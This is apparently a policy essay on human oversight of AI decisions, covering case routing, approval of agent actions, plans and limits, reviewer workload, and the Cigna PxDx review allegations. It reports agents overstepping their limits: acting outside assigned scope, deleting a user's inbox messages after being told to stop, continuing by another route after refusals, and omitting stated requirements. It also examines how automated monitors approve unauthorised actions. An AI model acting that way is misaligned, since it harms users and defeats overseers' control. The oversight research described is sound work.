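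In medicine, a mistake can also harm the patient. For its pilot, CMS chose treatments, such as implanted nerve stimulators, that it considers prone to fraud or waste and potentially dangerous to patients who don't need them. If an unnecessary operation causes a $20,000 loss, a $5 review that catches half the errors is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 0.05%. With a threshold that low, nearly every approval needs a person as well. Utah faces a milder version of the problem in a pilot that lets AI renew certain routine prescriptions by itself.

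Refusals can also do less harm than expected. The Federal Register notice of the WISeR pilot (2025) cites an earlier programme that required prior authorisation for repeated non-emergency ambulance trips. Medicare refused some patients, but the evidence showed no increase in emergency visits, hospital admissions or deaths. The notice was written to support the new pilot, and ambulance trips differ from surgery, but an office still has to estimate the possible loss from both refusals and approvals.

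One-sided automation therefore suits decisions like small hardship payments, where a wrongful refusal is much worse than a wrongful approval. But the $200 figure holds only if mistakes are unrelated. If a fraudster finds a forged bank statement that the software accepts and submits it a hundred times, the office loses $20,000. The office can limit this risk by capping daily automatic payments and searching approved applications for repeated documents or bank accounts.

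CMS plans to decide whether some requests need review based on the provider's record instead of the individual case. Doctors whose requests have consistently met the criteria would be exempt from review for a fixed period, after which CMS would re-evaluate them. This saves time for doctors who keep meeting the criteria, but somebody has to watch for changes in doctors' behaviour during the exemption.

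### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest evidence on routing comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in the screening programme. The trial tested whether AI could identify the mammograms that need only one radiologist.

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual two readers without AI between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on mammograms with scores of 8 and above. The radiologists knew the risk score, but they first read the image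 without the marks and then looked again with them. Radiologists made every decision about whether to recall a woman for further tests.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the results after two years of follow-up. Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result, either before the next screening or within two years of the last one.

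| | AI-supported screening | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

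Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with no significant increase in false alarms. The trial did not measure the time saved, but 48,444 fewer readings would save about 970 hours at the rate Lång and colleagues assume, 50 readings an hour.

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced 12% fewer interval cancers, but the difference was not statistically significant, as an expert panel notes in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. The data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The trial aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it did. This is good evidence that one reader with AI can safely replace two readers for most mammograms, but the evidence that women are better off is weaker.

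The rise in sensitivity comes mostly from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, and only slightly from the 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. There were 23 more in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and may never do so. About half of that increase was high-grade, however. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89) or large (38 against 48). These differences are encouraging, but the researchers present them only as descriptive.

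The trial cannot show how much of the benefit came from routing, because the software also marked suspicious areas. It used one brand of AI and one type of mammography machine, and the radiologists were mostly experienced and all worked at a single centre. Lång and colleagues also warn that radiologists may come to rely too much on the AI once they believe it is safe. Many Swedish regions have nevertheless begun to adopt the method.

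### Whether anyone needs to read the safest cases

In MASAI, at least one person read every mammogram. An earlier analysis of roughly the first 40,000 women in the AI group shows why a hospital might be tempted to let the software replace that last reader.

| Risk score | Mammograms | Readers | Cancers found | Mammograms per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | About 5,000 |
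| 8 to 9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 14 |

If nobody had read the mammograms with scores of 1 to 7, the number of readings would have fallen by about 80% instead of 44%, and screening would have missed six of the 244 cancers. The rule for reviews gives the cost of finding those six. Each one requires 5,000 readings, which take a radiologist about 100 hours. At an assumed $200 an hour, that is $20,000 per cancer found, before counting false alarms. Many health services would pay that, but a service with too few radiologists might find more cancers by using those hours elsewhere.

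Either choice is defensible, but MASAI only changed how many people looked at each mammogram. Leaving the low-scoring mammograms unread would let software clear three quarters of the women, and the trial did not test whether that is safe.

### How routing goes wrong

A threshold sends only the software's low-confidence cases to people, so they never see its high-confidence errors. The mammography software used in MASAI illustrates this problem. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares it with a newer version, using past mammograms. The share of screen-detected cancers that received the top score rose from 87.1% to 93.5%, but the share of interval cancers that did so stayed at about 45%. The newer version was therefore better at flagging cancers that radiologists had already found, but no better at flagging those they had missed. More than half of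 the interval cancers would still have gone to a single reader.

Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, found confident errors in a language model as well. She had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics and compared its answers with human coders' labels. A hypothetical rule would send every answer with a score below 0.99 to a person. With her default settings, the rule would have flagged 36% of the answers. Of the rest, which nobody would have reviewed, 16.4% disagreed with the human label.

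Comparing several versions of the model does not solve this. Yorke ran it with eight settings, and all eight gave the same topic for 908 questions. For 191 of those questions (21%), the shared answer differed from the human label. Some of the human labels may be wrong, but eight versions of one model can all make the same mistake.

The settings also changed which applicants would be reviewed. The model was about equally accurate under all eight, at 68% to 70%, but the same 0.99 threshold flagged from 0.9% to 41% of its answers. The lowest rate came from asking the model to reason step by step before it answered. This may be partly because Yorke's method could then read the score before the model had reached its final answer, but an office could easily make the same mistake. At those rates, the hardship office would send caseworkers 98 applications a day under one setting and two a day under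 another, with no change in its written policy.

Scores can also become less reliable while the settings stay the same. Suppose that when the office sets its threshold, the software makes errors on 2% of the applications it scores at 98%. Then a large bank changes the layout of its statements, and the error rate among these applications rises to 8%. That is above the 5% at which approvals need review, but the software still scores these applications at 98% and approves them. Nirujan and colleagues describe monitoring tools that detect such changes in incoming data without slowing the software, but they found few studies that evaluate these tools in realistic conditions.

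### Sending some of the other cases to people

The best remedy is to send people a random share of the cases that would otherwise go unreviewed. If caseworkers see only what the software flags, the office can measure errors among the flagged cases but not among the rest. The mammography researchers could eventually count interval cancers because the women became ill and saw a doctor, but the hardship office will rarely hear from someone it paid by mistake.

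Suppose the office reviews a random 5% of its 130 clear approvals each day, which is six or seven cases and takes about an hour. The office uses these reviews to find out the chance of error, which the earlier rule depends on. The rule alone would not justify them, because each review costs $5 and prevents an average loss of $2, for a net cost of about $20 a day. Over 20 working days, caseworkers who catch half the errors in the sample would find about one if the error rate was still 2%, and about five if it had risen to 8%.

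The caseworkers should not know which applications are in the sample, or they may read them differently. Ideally, they should also decide without seeing the software's answer. The sample should cover each type of application, because an acceptable average can hide one type that the software nearly always gets wrong. In Yorke's experiment, for example, 440 of the 480 answers to questions about public lands disagreed with the human label.

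A random sample takes weeks to reveal a problem, which is too slow when someone changes the settings. Before changing the model, its instructions or the threshold, the office can run the old and new versions on the same past applications and list those that would no longer go to a caseworker. The manager responsible for the decisions should read some of those applications before approving the change.

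## Where to place the approval: each action, the plan or the limits

Once people have chosen which cases need a person, they still have to decide when that person should step in. An AI agent may take a dozen actions to finish one task. Someone can approve every action, approve the agent's plan before it starts, or set limits in advance and handle only the exceptions.

Suppose the hardship office has an agent gather documents, and the agent takes 12 actions per application, such as looking up a record or requesting a bank statement. That makes 2,880 actions a day. For the table, suppose also that a person spends ten seconds on each action, a minute on each plan and five minutes on each exception, and that one action in 200 falls outside the limits.

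| What the person approves | What she sees | Interruptions a day | Staff time a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | One step, just before it happens | 2,880 | 8 hours |
| Each plan | The whole job, as the agent intends to do it | 240 | 4 hours |
| Limits, then exceptions | The rules beforehand, then the unusual cases and a log of the rest | About 14 | Just over 1 hour, plus time to write and revise the limits |

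Approving every action would add eight hours a day to the 20 that staff already spend gathering documents, and it is a strict control only if people stay attentive through thousands of requests. The best evidence on whether they do comes from coding agents, which change software and run commands on a computer, because programmers were the first to use agents on a large scale.

### Approving every action

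Many coding agents can ask for permission before they run a command. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about these requests. One complained that approving them defeats the point of working faster, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". A third of those who answered the questions on permissions said they had become less careful over time. This is approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention because they have to approve many things, nearly all of them harmless.

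The requests are often hard to judge even for someone who reads them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, a 2026 survey of approval designs, found that the most common kind of request, a raw command on a single line, gives the least information. If the command runs a script, for instance, the line doesn't show what the script does. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds that the action itself may not contain the information someone needs. A request for an applicant's bank statement looks routine unless the reader knows that she withdrew her application yesterday.

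In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), the AI company Anthropic describes an experiment on its coding agent, Claude Code. It paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The company then gave the same commands to an automated check, an AI model that reviews an agent's actions and blocks those it judges too risky.

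| | Testers | Automated check |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands caught, out of 1,053 | 143 (13.6%) | 937 (89%) |
| Caught by one and missed by the other | 6 | 800 |
| Effect of a longer session | From about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 requests | None |

If a tester and the check had both reviewed every command, they would have caught 943, only six more than the check alone.

Anthropic found that people approved 97% of single actions in ordinary use. A quarter of interactive sessions begin with permission requests switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 study of how agents handle people's files, links 80 of the 290 reports it examined to users who had let the agent approve everything. A strict approval rule can therefore leave an organisation with less control than a moderate one. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if approvals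 are a formality, the agent is more autonomous in practice than the firm's policy describes.

### What the experiment supports

These results are good evidence against relying on people to approve commands one by one, but weaker evidence about how well people can oversee an agent. Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if customers let it run for longer. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a file had been deleted. Programmers with their own code at risk might check more carefully. The fall from 17% to 5% may also partly reflect which testers reached the fiftieth request, since people who click without reading get there sooner.

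The planted command may also have made the check look more effective than it would be against an agent's own mistakes. The command was clearly dangerous and presumably had little to do with the task, whereas an agent's mistakes tend to look like reasonable steps towards what the user wanted. The experiment compared the check only with ordinary permission requests, not with fewer or clearer ones.

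The 97% approval rate proves little by itself, since most of the requests were probably harmless.

Anthropic also examined real work sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Of the sessions in which people approved actions themselves, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. And because every session had been flagged, neither percentage is a rate for ordinary use.

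An earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports less favourable results. An earlier version of the check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary work and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic concedes that the check is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. Even after the August experiment, it still advises customers to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

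A check with these error rates can still make better use of a person's attention. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, someone who has to approve every action sees 999 harmless ones for each harmful one. If she reviews only the actions the check would block, she sees about five in 1,000. Four are harmless (0.4% of 999), and the check catches the harmful one 83% of the time. About one in six of the actions she sees is then harmful, which gives her a reason to read them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes a similar argument with two hypothetical systems, one that refers five actions a day to a reviewer and one that refers five hundred. The second nominally has more oversight but a worse outcome, because the reviewer tires.

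### Approving the plan

In the August figures, users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval and 3% of single actions. A plan is easier to judge partly because it concerns choices people already make. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to classify the decisions in about 400,000 sessions. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work.

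The 39% doesn't measure how many bad plans people catch, because rejecting a plan is a normal way to ask for changes and many of the rejected plans may have been harmless. The rate also varies between products. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *Waypoint*, cite another coding system whose users approved 82% of plans. Six of the ten practitioners they interviewed skimmed plans, limited their reading time or let plans through, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. Some did so for a sensible reason, because they could reverse the work or intended to inspect the result. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), an experiment in which 248 people used agents for everyday tasks such as booking flights, found that people can also wrongly trust plans that seem plausible.

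A plan therefore has to show the reader where it might be wrong. Suppose the hardship office asks an agent to merge 600 duplicate applicant records. Adapting the format that Felder and colleagues designed, the plan should contain:

- the intended result and what the agent will leave alone, such as records with an open appeal;
- what the agent examined, and what it couldn't reach;
- its assumptions and the evidence for each, for example that two records with the same name and date of birth belong to one person;
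- the choices that matter and the alternatives it rejected, such as which address to keep when two records differ;
- a test of whether the work succeeded, and who will judge anything that software can't test.

A manager who reads in the plan that the agent will match people by name and date of birth can object that twins sometimes share an initial and that clerks mistype dates. She would be unlikely to think of this while approving the 340th merge. The office should also list in the plan any steps it can't undo.

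The second item on the list is easy to leave out. One practitioner described a plan that was impossible to carry out because of a network restriction recorded only in another team's documents. The plan looked complete, and nothing in it showed that the agent had never seen those documents.

Felder and colleagues tested their format with 16 developers, who each planned one feature with it and another with the ordinary planning mode of Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. With the new format, developers commented more often on what the software should do and how to verify it. They felt more in control but took longer. Feeling more in control doesn't mean they caught more mistakes, though an office could reasonably accept a slower review for a job that affects 600 people's records.

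Approving a plan also covers only what the agent intends to do. One practitioner saw an agent explain the requirements correctly and then omit them from its work. The agent should therefore stop and return for approval if an assumption turns out to be false or it needs to do something the plan doesn't mention. Someone should also test the result against the plan.

Approving plans suits work that differs each time. If the agent submitted the same plan for gathering documents 240 times a day, the manager would soon approve it without reading it. It makes more sense for her to examine that plan carefully once and turn it into limits.

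### Setting limits in advance

Pre-authorised limits work only if they reflect what the person wants, and people leave much of that unsaid. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the automated checks in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on deliberately ambiguous tasks. In one, a user asks an agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The agent proposes to delete a colleague's files, and the check approves the deletion.

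The three checks approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went beyond the permitted scope. Claude Code's check did best but still approved 13 of 24, although it had caught 89% of the planted commands in the company's own experiment. It probably did worse here because the planted commands were dangerous in themselves, whereas deleting old files is routine unless they belong to someone else. Of the 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. More capable models didn't reliably do better, which is unsurprising if only the user knew the missing information.

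Yang and colleagues then added one statement to each request, saying where the agent could act, whose objects it could change and which part of the system those objects had to belong to. When the checks reviewed the same actions again, the share they wrongly approved fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and they also blocked fewer permitted actions. When the agents repeated the tasks with the statement, they proposed no action outside the scope in 384 runs. The statements were complete because the researchers took them from the benchmark's answer key, whereas a busy manager might leave something out.

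*However, people often avoid committing to a rule.* Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group reviewed every action. For a second group, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to them. A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

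| | Approving every action | Automated screening | Rules set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Actions beyond the task that were blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Every action involving private data went beyond the task, so a "never" rule for private data would have blocked all of these actions without stopping any useful work, but only 10 of 35 people chose it. As a group, the rule writers felt about as much in control as the other groups did.

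In Yan's experiment, people who were asked to approve each action blocked 60% of the overreaching ones, while the testers in the company's experiment caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but Yan's participants saw only 18 requests, in plain language, and more than a third of those should have been refused. People probably do better when the requests are few and readable.

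The four categories were also very broad. Someone who wants the agent to pay for a taxi but not a lounge pass can't express that with a single rule on spending. The hardship office would have the same problem with "ask before sharing personal data." A better limit would be: "For an open application, request the last three months of statements from the bank the applicant named. Make one request per bank. Contact nobody else." This specifies what the agent may do, for whom and how often, and it settles nearly every case in advance.

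The office should also enforce the limit in software where it can. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox and continued when she told it to stop. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) estimates that a coding agent's built-in controls could enforce only 16.6% of the security rules that developers write for it, and says even that figure is too high. For example, a simple block on certain files or commands can't enforce "never commit secrets", because that rule depends on content. The hardship office can avoid much of this problem by giving the agent an account that can read applicants' records but not change them.

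Where a limit does need judgement, a breach should count as a breach even if the likely damage is small. Yang and colleagues found that one of the checks sometimes identified an action as unauthorised but approved it anyway because the risk seemed modest. A refusal also needs a clear scope. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests, after which the agent stopped asking and continued by another route. He couldn't tell whether it was still complying with his refusals. When the manager refuses a request, she should state whether she means, for example, "don't open this file" or "don't use this information".

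Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approval as a preference, since the person may only have been tired or in a hurry. When a caseworker has approved the same request 50 times, the software can suggest a new limit, but the manager should decide whether to adopt it.

### Watching and interrupting

People who stop approving single actions may still supervise the agent in other ways. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, compared users of Claude Code with different amounts of experience. Newer users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%. (A turn is the work an agent does between one message from the user and the next.)

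Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions in advance to monitoring and stepping in. It therefore argues that rules requiring people to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more cautious about the same data, noting that experienced users don't intervene much more often. They may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. The data can't show whether they step in at the right moments, and an interruption after a harmful action may be too late.

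The survey by Salerno and colleagues suggests that people differ in when and how closely they check an agent's work. Of those asked, 69% said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent while it works, and 52% said they check the result at the end. But 40% said they let it run with little active monitoring.

This way of supervising may also work less well outside software. Programmers can test code before releasing it and restore an earlier version if it fails, but a caseworker has no quick way to test whether a refusal was right. Supervising refusals this way may also fall short of the ICO's standard of meaningful human involvement, which occasional checks don't meet. The hardship office can therefore use limits and monitoring for gathering documents, but not for refusals.

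### What must always come back to a person

Some actions should come back to a person however well the agent has performed. For the hardship office, these would include any action that:

- the office can't undo, such as sending a letter or permanently deleting a record;
- uses passwords, or personal data that the task doesn't require;
- affects people or records outside the stated scope;
- changes the agent's own limits, its access or the log of what it has done;
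- refuses a payment or makes an exception to the rules.

The agent should also return control when its limits repeatedly block it, since this suggests that either the limits or its approach is wrong. Claude Code goes back to asking for approval after the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

This need not produce many interruptions. In the February study, which used Claude to classify nearly a million agent actions, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. If that share held for the office, 23 of its 2,880 daily actions would come back for approval, few enough for someone to read properly. Salerno and colleagues recommend that each request show whether the action can be undone and how. A reviewer can judge "Send this applicant's medical letter to her landlord; cannot be recalled" much more easily than a line of code.

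Even then, a person may approve an action that should be blocked. In Yan's experiment, the automated screening referred all seven overreaching actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. If the office already knows that an agent should never do something, it should block the action instead of asking for approval. If the work still needs doing, a member of staff can do it herself, as one of the programmers preferred for deletions.

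## Keeping human review real when volume rises

An office can choose carefully which cases need human review and still give reviewers too little time to examine them. This is often unintentional, because the people who speed up the earlier steps don't control how many hours the reviewers have.

### How faster intake starves review

Suppose the hardship office now has eight reviewers, each with six hours a day to decide applications, for a total of 48 hours, up from 35 in earlier examples. A person decides every application, and 240 applications at ten minutes each take 40 hours. The reviewers' load, the share of their available time they are busy, is therefore 83%.

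The office then adds an AI assistant to its website to help people complete the form. More people who need the money manage to apply, and applications double to 480 a day. The software easily gathers and summarises the extra files, but at ten minutes per application, reviewing all 480 would take 80 hours a day, and the reviewers still have 48. To keep up, they can spend an average of only six minutes on each application.

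The review shrank by 40%, although no one decided to cut it. The web team improved the form, the reviewers cleared their queue, and the manager got twice as many decisions for the same review budget. The written policy still requires a person to decide every application.

The number of errors that reviewers miss can grow faster than the number of applications. Suppose the software recommends the wrong outcome for 2% of applications, and reviewers catch half of these errors when they spend ten minutes on each application but only 30% when they spend six. With the higher volume and shorter reviews, missed errors would rise from about 2.4 a day to about 6.7, nearly three times as many. These catch rates are assumptions, and an office would have to measure its own.

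If the reviewers keep spending ten minutes on each application, they can finish at most 288 a day, and the backlog grows by 192 a day. After 20 working days, 3,840 applications are waiting, which is more than 13 days' work. The delay is bad for applicants, but at least the manager can see the backlog.

### Why waiting rises so steeply

Waiting becomes a problem well before reviewers reach full load. In the simplest queue model, cases arrive at random, one reviewer takes them in order, and review times vary widely around an average. The average number of cases waiting or under review is then load/(1 − load), where load is the share of the reviewer's time spent on reviews.

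To derive this, let u be the load, s the average review time and n the average number of cases she has. A new case waits an average of ns for the cases ahead of it, since in this model even the case she has already started has an average of s left. Its own review takes another s on average, so it spends an average of (n + 1)s with her. By Little's law, n equals the arrival rate times this average time. The arrival rate times s is u, so n = u(n + 1), which gives n = u/(1 − u).

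The average wait before a review starts is this ratio times the average review time, which is ten minutes here.

| Load | Applications a day for eight reviewers | load/(1 − load) | Average wait if each reviewer has her own queue | Average wait if all eight share a queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 83% | 240 | 5 | 50 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 90% | 259 | 9 | 1.5 hours | 9 minutes |
| 95% | 274 | 19 | 3.2 hours | 21 minutes |
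| 99% | 285 | 99 | 16.5 hours | 2 hours |

A 14% rise in applications, or 34 more a day, raises reviewers' load from 83% to 95% of capacity and nearly quadruples the wait in a single reviewer's queue. The wait grows this much because applications come in bunches, which reviewers clear in their spare time, and each reviewer's spare time falls from an hour a day to 18 minutes.

The last column models several reviewers sharing a queue. Sharing shortens the wait because nobody sits idle while a colleague has a pile of files, so an office that gives each reviewer her own list can save time at almost no cost by switching to a shared queue. The wait still grows about fivefold between 83% and 95%. Real queues are usually less regular than either model, since applications may surge before rent is due and reviewers take holidays, so the table is more useful for showing how waits grow than for predicting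 them.

Cutting the number of reviewers from eight to seven would raise the share of time they are busy from 83% to 95% for the same 240 applications. A manager who sees the 83% figure may conclude that she can spare a reviewer.

### Protecting the reviewers' time

The office has several ways to keep ten minutes for each review when it receives 480 applications a day.

| Remedy | Applications reviewed a day | Hours needed | Hours available | Load | Main cost |
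|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap intake at 240 | 240 | 40 | 48 | 83% | 240 people a day have to wait to apply |
| Add eight reviewers | 480 | 80 | 96 | 83% | $1,440 a day |
| Review fewer applications | 233 | 39 | 48 | 81% | About five wrongful payments a day |

Capping intake suits work the organisation creates for itself, such as an agent's proposals to recheck old payments. It works badly for hardship applications, because the people turned away still need food but the office no longer counts them as waiting.

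AI saved more than enough staff time to cover the added reviewers. It freed 172 staff hours a day on the original 240 applications, while the other 240 need 48 hours of reviewers' time and 28 hours of other work, or 76 hours in all. An office that kept its staff could train some of them as reviewers, but one that has already cut them would have to hire again.

The hardship office can review fewer applications by using the routing described earlier. Reviewers decide the 220 refusals and doubtful approvals, plus a random 5% of the 260 clear approvals. This is probably the office's best option, provided that wrongful payments stay rare and cost little.

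A fourth remedy is to slow the AI system when reviewers have too much work. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, advises organisations to set a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer. If the work exceeds that load, the system must add a delay, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. The hardship office could stop its agent from proposing rechecks of old payments whenever more than a day's applications were waiting. Then a tired reviewer wouldn't have to complain before anything changed. But pausing an agent doesn't stop people from applying, so if 480 applications keep arriving, the office still needs one of the other remedies.

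Naito (2026), in *The Supervision Paradox*, argues that limiting AI's output is the only way to keep losses bounded where mistakes are very damaging and nobody can check the work mechanically. Naito reasons that people's capacity to scrutinise work has a biological limit that neither training nor tools can raise much, and therefore predicts that organisations will give AI less autonomy in such fields as it becomes more capable.

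One person can review only a limited number of cases, but an organisation can employ more reviewers. It can also send them fewer cases if the software becomes more accurate, even as volume grows, provided the error rate falls fast enough. Naito's argument is theoretical and doesn't show that improvements in accuracy will always be too small to offset growth. A daily cap on each reviewer's cases is still sensible, because it stops the office from handling more cases by quietly shortening reviews.

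### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

The best-known allegation of empty review concerns Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, and PxDx, a system much older than today's AI. PxDx compares the diagnosis on a claim with a list of the tests and treatments Cigna accepts for that diagnosis. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had used it to refuse over 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal documents. Former employees said that doctors signed the refusals in batches without opening patients' files, and one said that signing 50 took ten seconds.

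Reviewing 300,000 refusals at 1.2 seconds each takes 100 hours. At ten minutes each, it would take 50,000 hours, or two months' work for more than 200 doctors working six hours a day. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the list, told ProPublica that reviewing each refusal manually would mean hiring many more doctors.

Each month, Cigna sent its medical directors a scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared cases. One director had denied 121,000 claims in two months, and an auditor could have concluded from the same figures that she wasn't reading the files. Appeals were unlikely to reveal the problem, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

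Cigna disputes this account. It told ProPublica that the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say doctors rejected claims without examining them. It also said the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody was denied care. In a later ProPublica article, a spokesperson said the original report had created "many mischaracterizations and misleading perceptions".

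Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case continue in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The patients' insurance plans said that a medical director would decide whether treatment was medically necessary. Judge Dale Drozd rejected Cigna's reading that an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He added that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each request allegedly could not even oversee the algorithm.

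At that stage a judge has to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so he did not find that Cigna had done any of this. He also ruled that three of the six plaintiffs could not pursue their claims about PxDx, because Cigna produced evidence that it hadn't used the system on their bills and they offered none in reply. According to Courthouse News, he dismissed the claims for wrongly refused benefits because the plaintiffs hadn't identified the terms of their plans that entitled them to payment. Cigna (2025) has since denied in its formal answer that PxDx is an "algorithm".

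In August 2026 the two sides were still gathering evidence. They said in their *Joint Stipulation* (2026) that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The two remaining plaintiffs planned to ask the court to let them represent other patients, and trial was scheduled for November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

If the allegations are true, a rule requiring a doctor to approve every refusal would not have protected these patients. Naito proposes banning batch approval, which would at least make a doctor open the cases one at a time. The doctor could still click through each case in a second, so the ban needs a check on how long reviews take.

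### Measures that expose an empty review

An office needs several measures, because reviewers can look diligent on any single one while examining very little.

| Measure | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case against time needed | That reviewers decided faster than anyone could read the file | That someone who took long enough was paying attention |
| Override rate against known error rate | That reviewers miss most errors, if they change far fewer outputs than are wrong | That they changed the right ones |
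| Share of seeded errors caught | How often reviewers catch known mistakes under their real workload | That they catch the software's own mistakes as often |
| Age of the oldest case in the queue | That reviewers are falling behind | That reviews are careful when the queue is short |

The office can find out how much time a case needs by having experienced staff decide a sample without pressure. It should then look at the distribution of review times as well as the average. An average of ten minutes could mean that half the applications got 19 minutes and the other half got one.

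A long review can also be inadequate, because the reviewer may have left the file open without reading it. Reid and colleagues suggest asking reviewers to reconstruct a sample of completed cases, including what happened, what evidence was used and where they could have intervened. This check takes more effort than reading a time log, but it is much harder to pass without having understood the case.

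Managers need to see queue age and review time together. If the queue stays short as volume rises, reviewers may have kept up only by reading less of each case, which a manager looking at queue age alone could mistake for good performance.

### What an override rate can prove

The override rate is the share of the software's outputs that reviewers change. It is hard to interpret unless the office knows how often the software is wrong, which it can estimate by having careful staff decide a random sample of cases without seeing the software's answers.

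Let p be the software's error rate, c the share of its errors that reviewers catch, and f the share of its correct outputs that they wrongly change. Then

override rate = pc + (1 − p)f

If the software is wrong 4% of the time and reviewers change only 1% of its outputs, they catch at most a quarter of its errors. But an override rate close to the error rate doesn't show how many errors reviewers catch, because some overrides may change correct outputs. A reviewer who catches half the errors and wrongly changes 1% of the correct outputs has an override rate of about 3%, as does one who catches a quarter of the errors and wrongly changes 2% of the correct outputs. Someone who changed 4% of the outputs at random would match the error rate but catch, on average, only one error in 25.

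Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, argues that a reviewer who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing. This is true over a long enough period. If the software is wrong 2% of the time and a reviewer catches half of its errors, she should override about one application in 100. If she reviews 30 applications a day, there is a 74% chance that she will override none of them on a given day. Over ten days that chance falls to 5%, so her manager should wait at least that long before concluding that she isn't reviewing.

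A manager should not set a target for overrides. Reviewers could meet it by changing correct outputs, and some of those changes would turn approvals into wrongful refusals.

### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a known mistake that the office places in the queue to see whether reviewers catch it. The dangerous commands that Anthropic showed to programmers were seeded errors. The hardship office could plant an application with someone else's bank statement, or one where the software recommends refusing a person who clearly qualifies. The office must intercept these cases before a letter or payment goes out.

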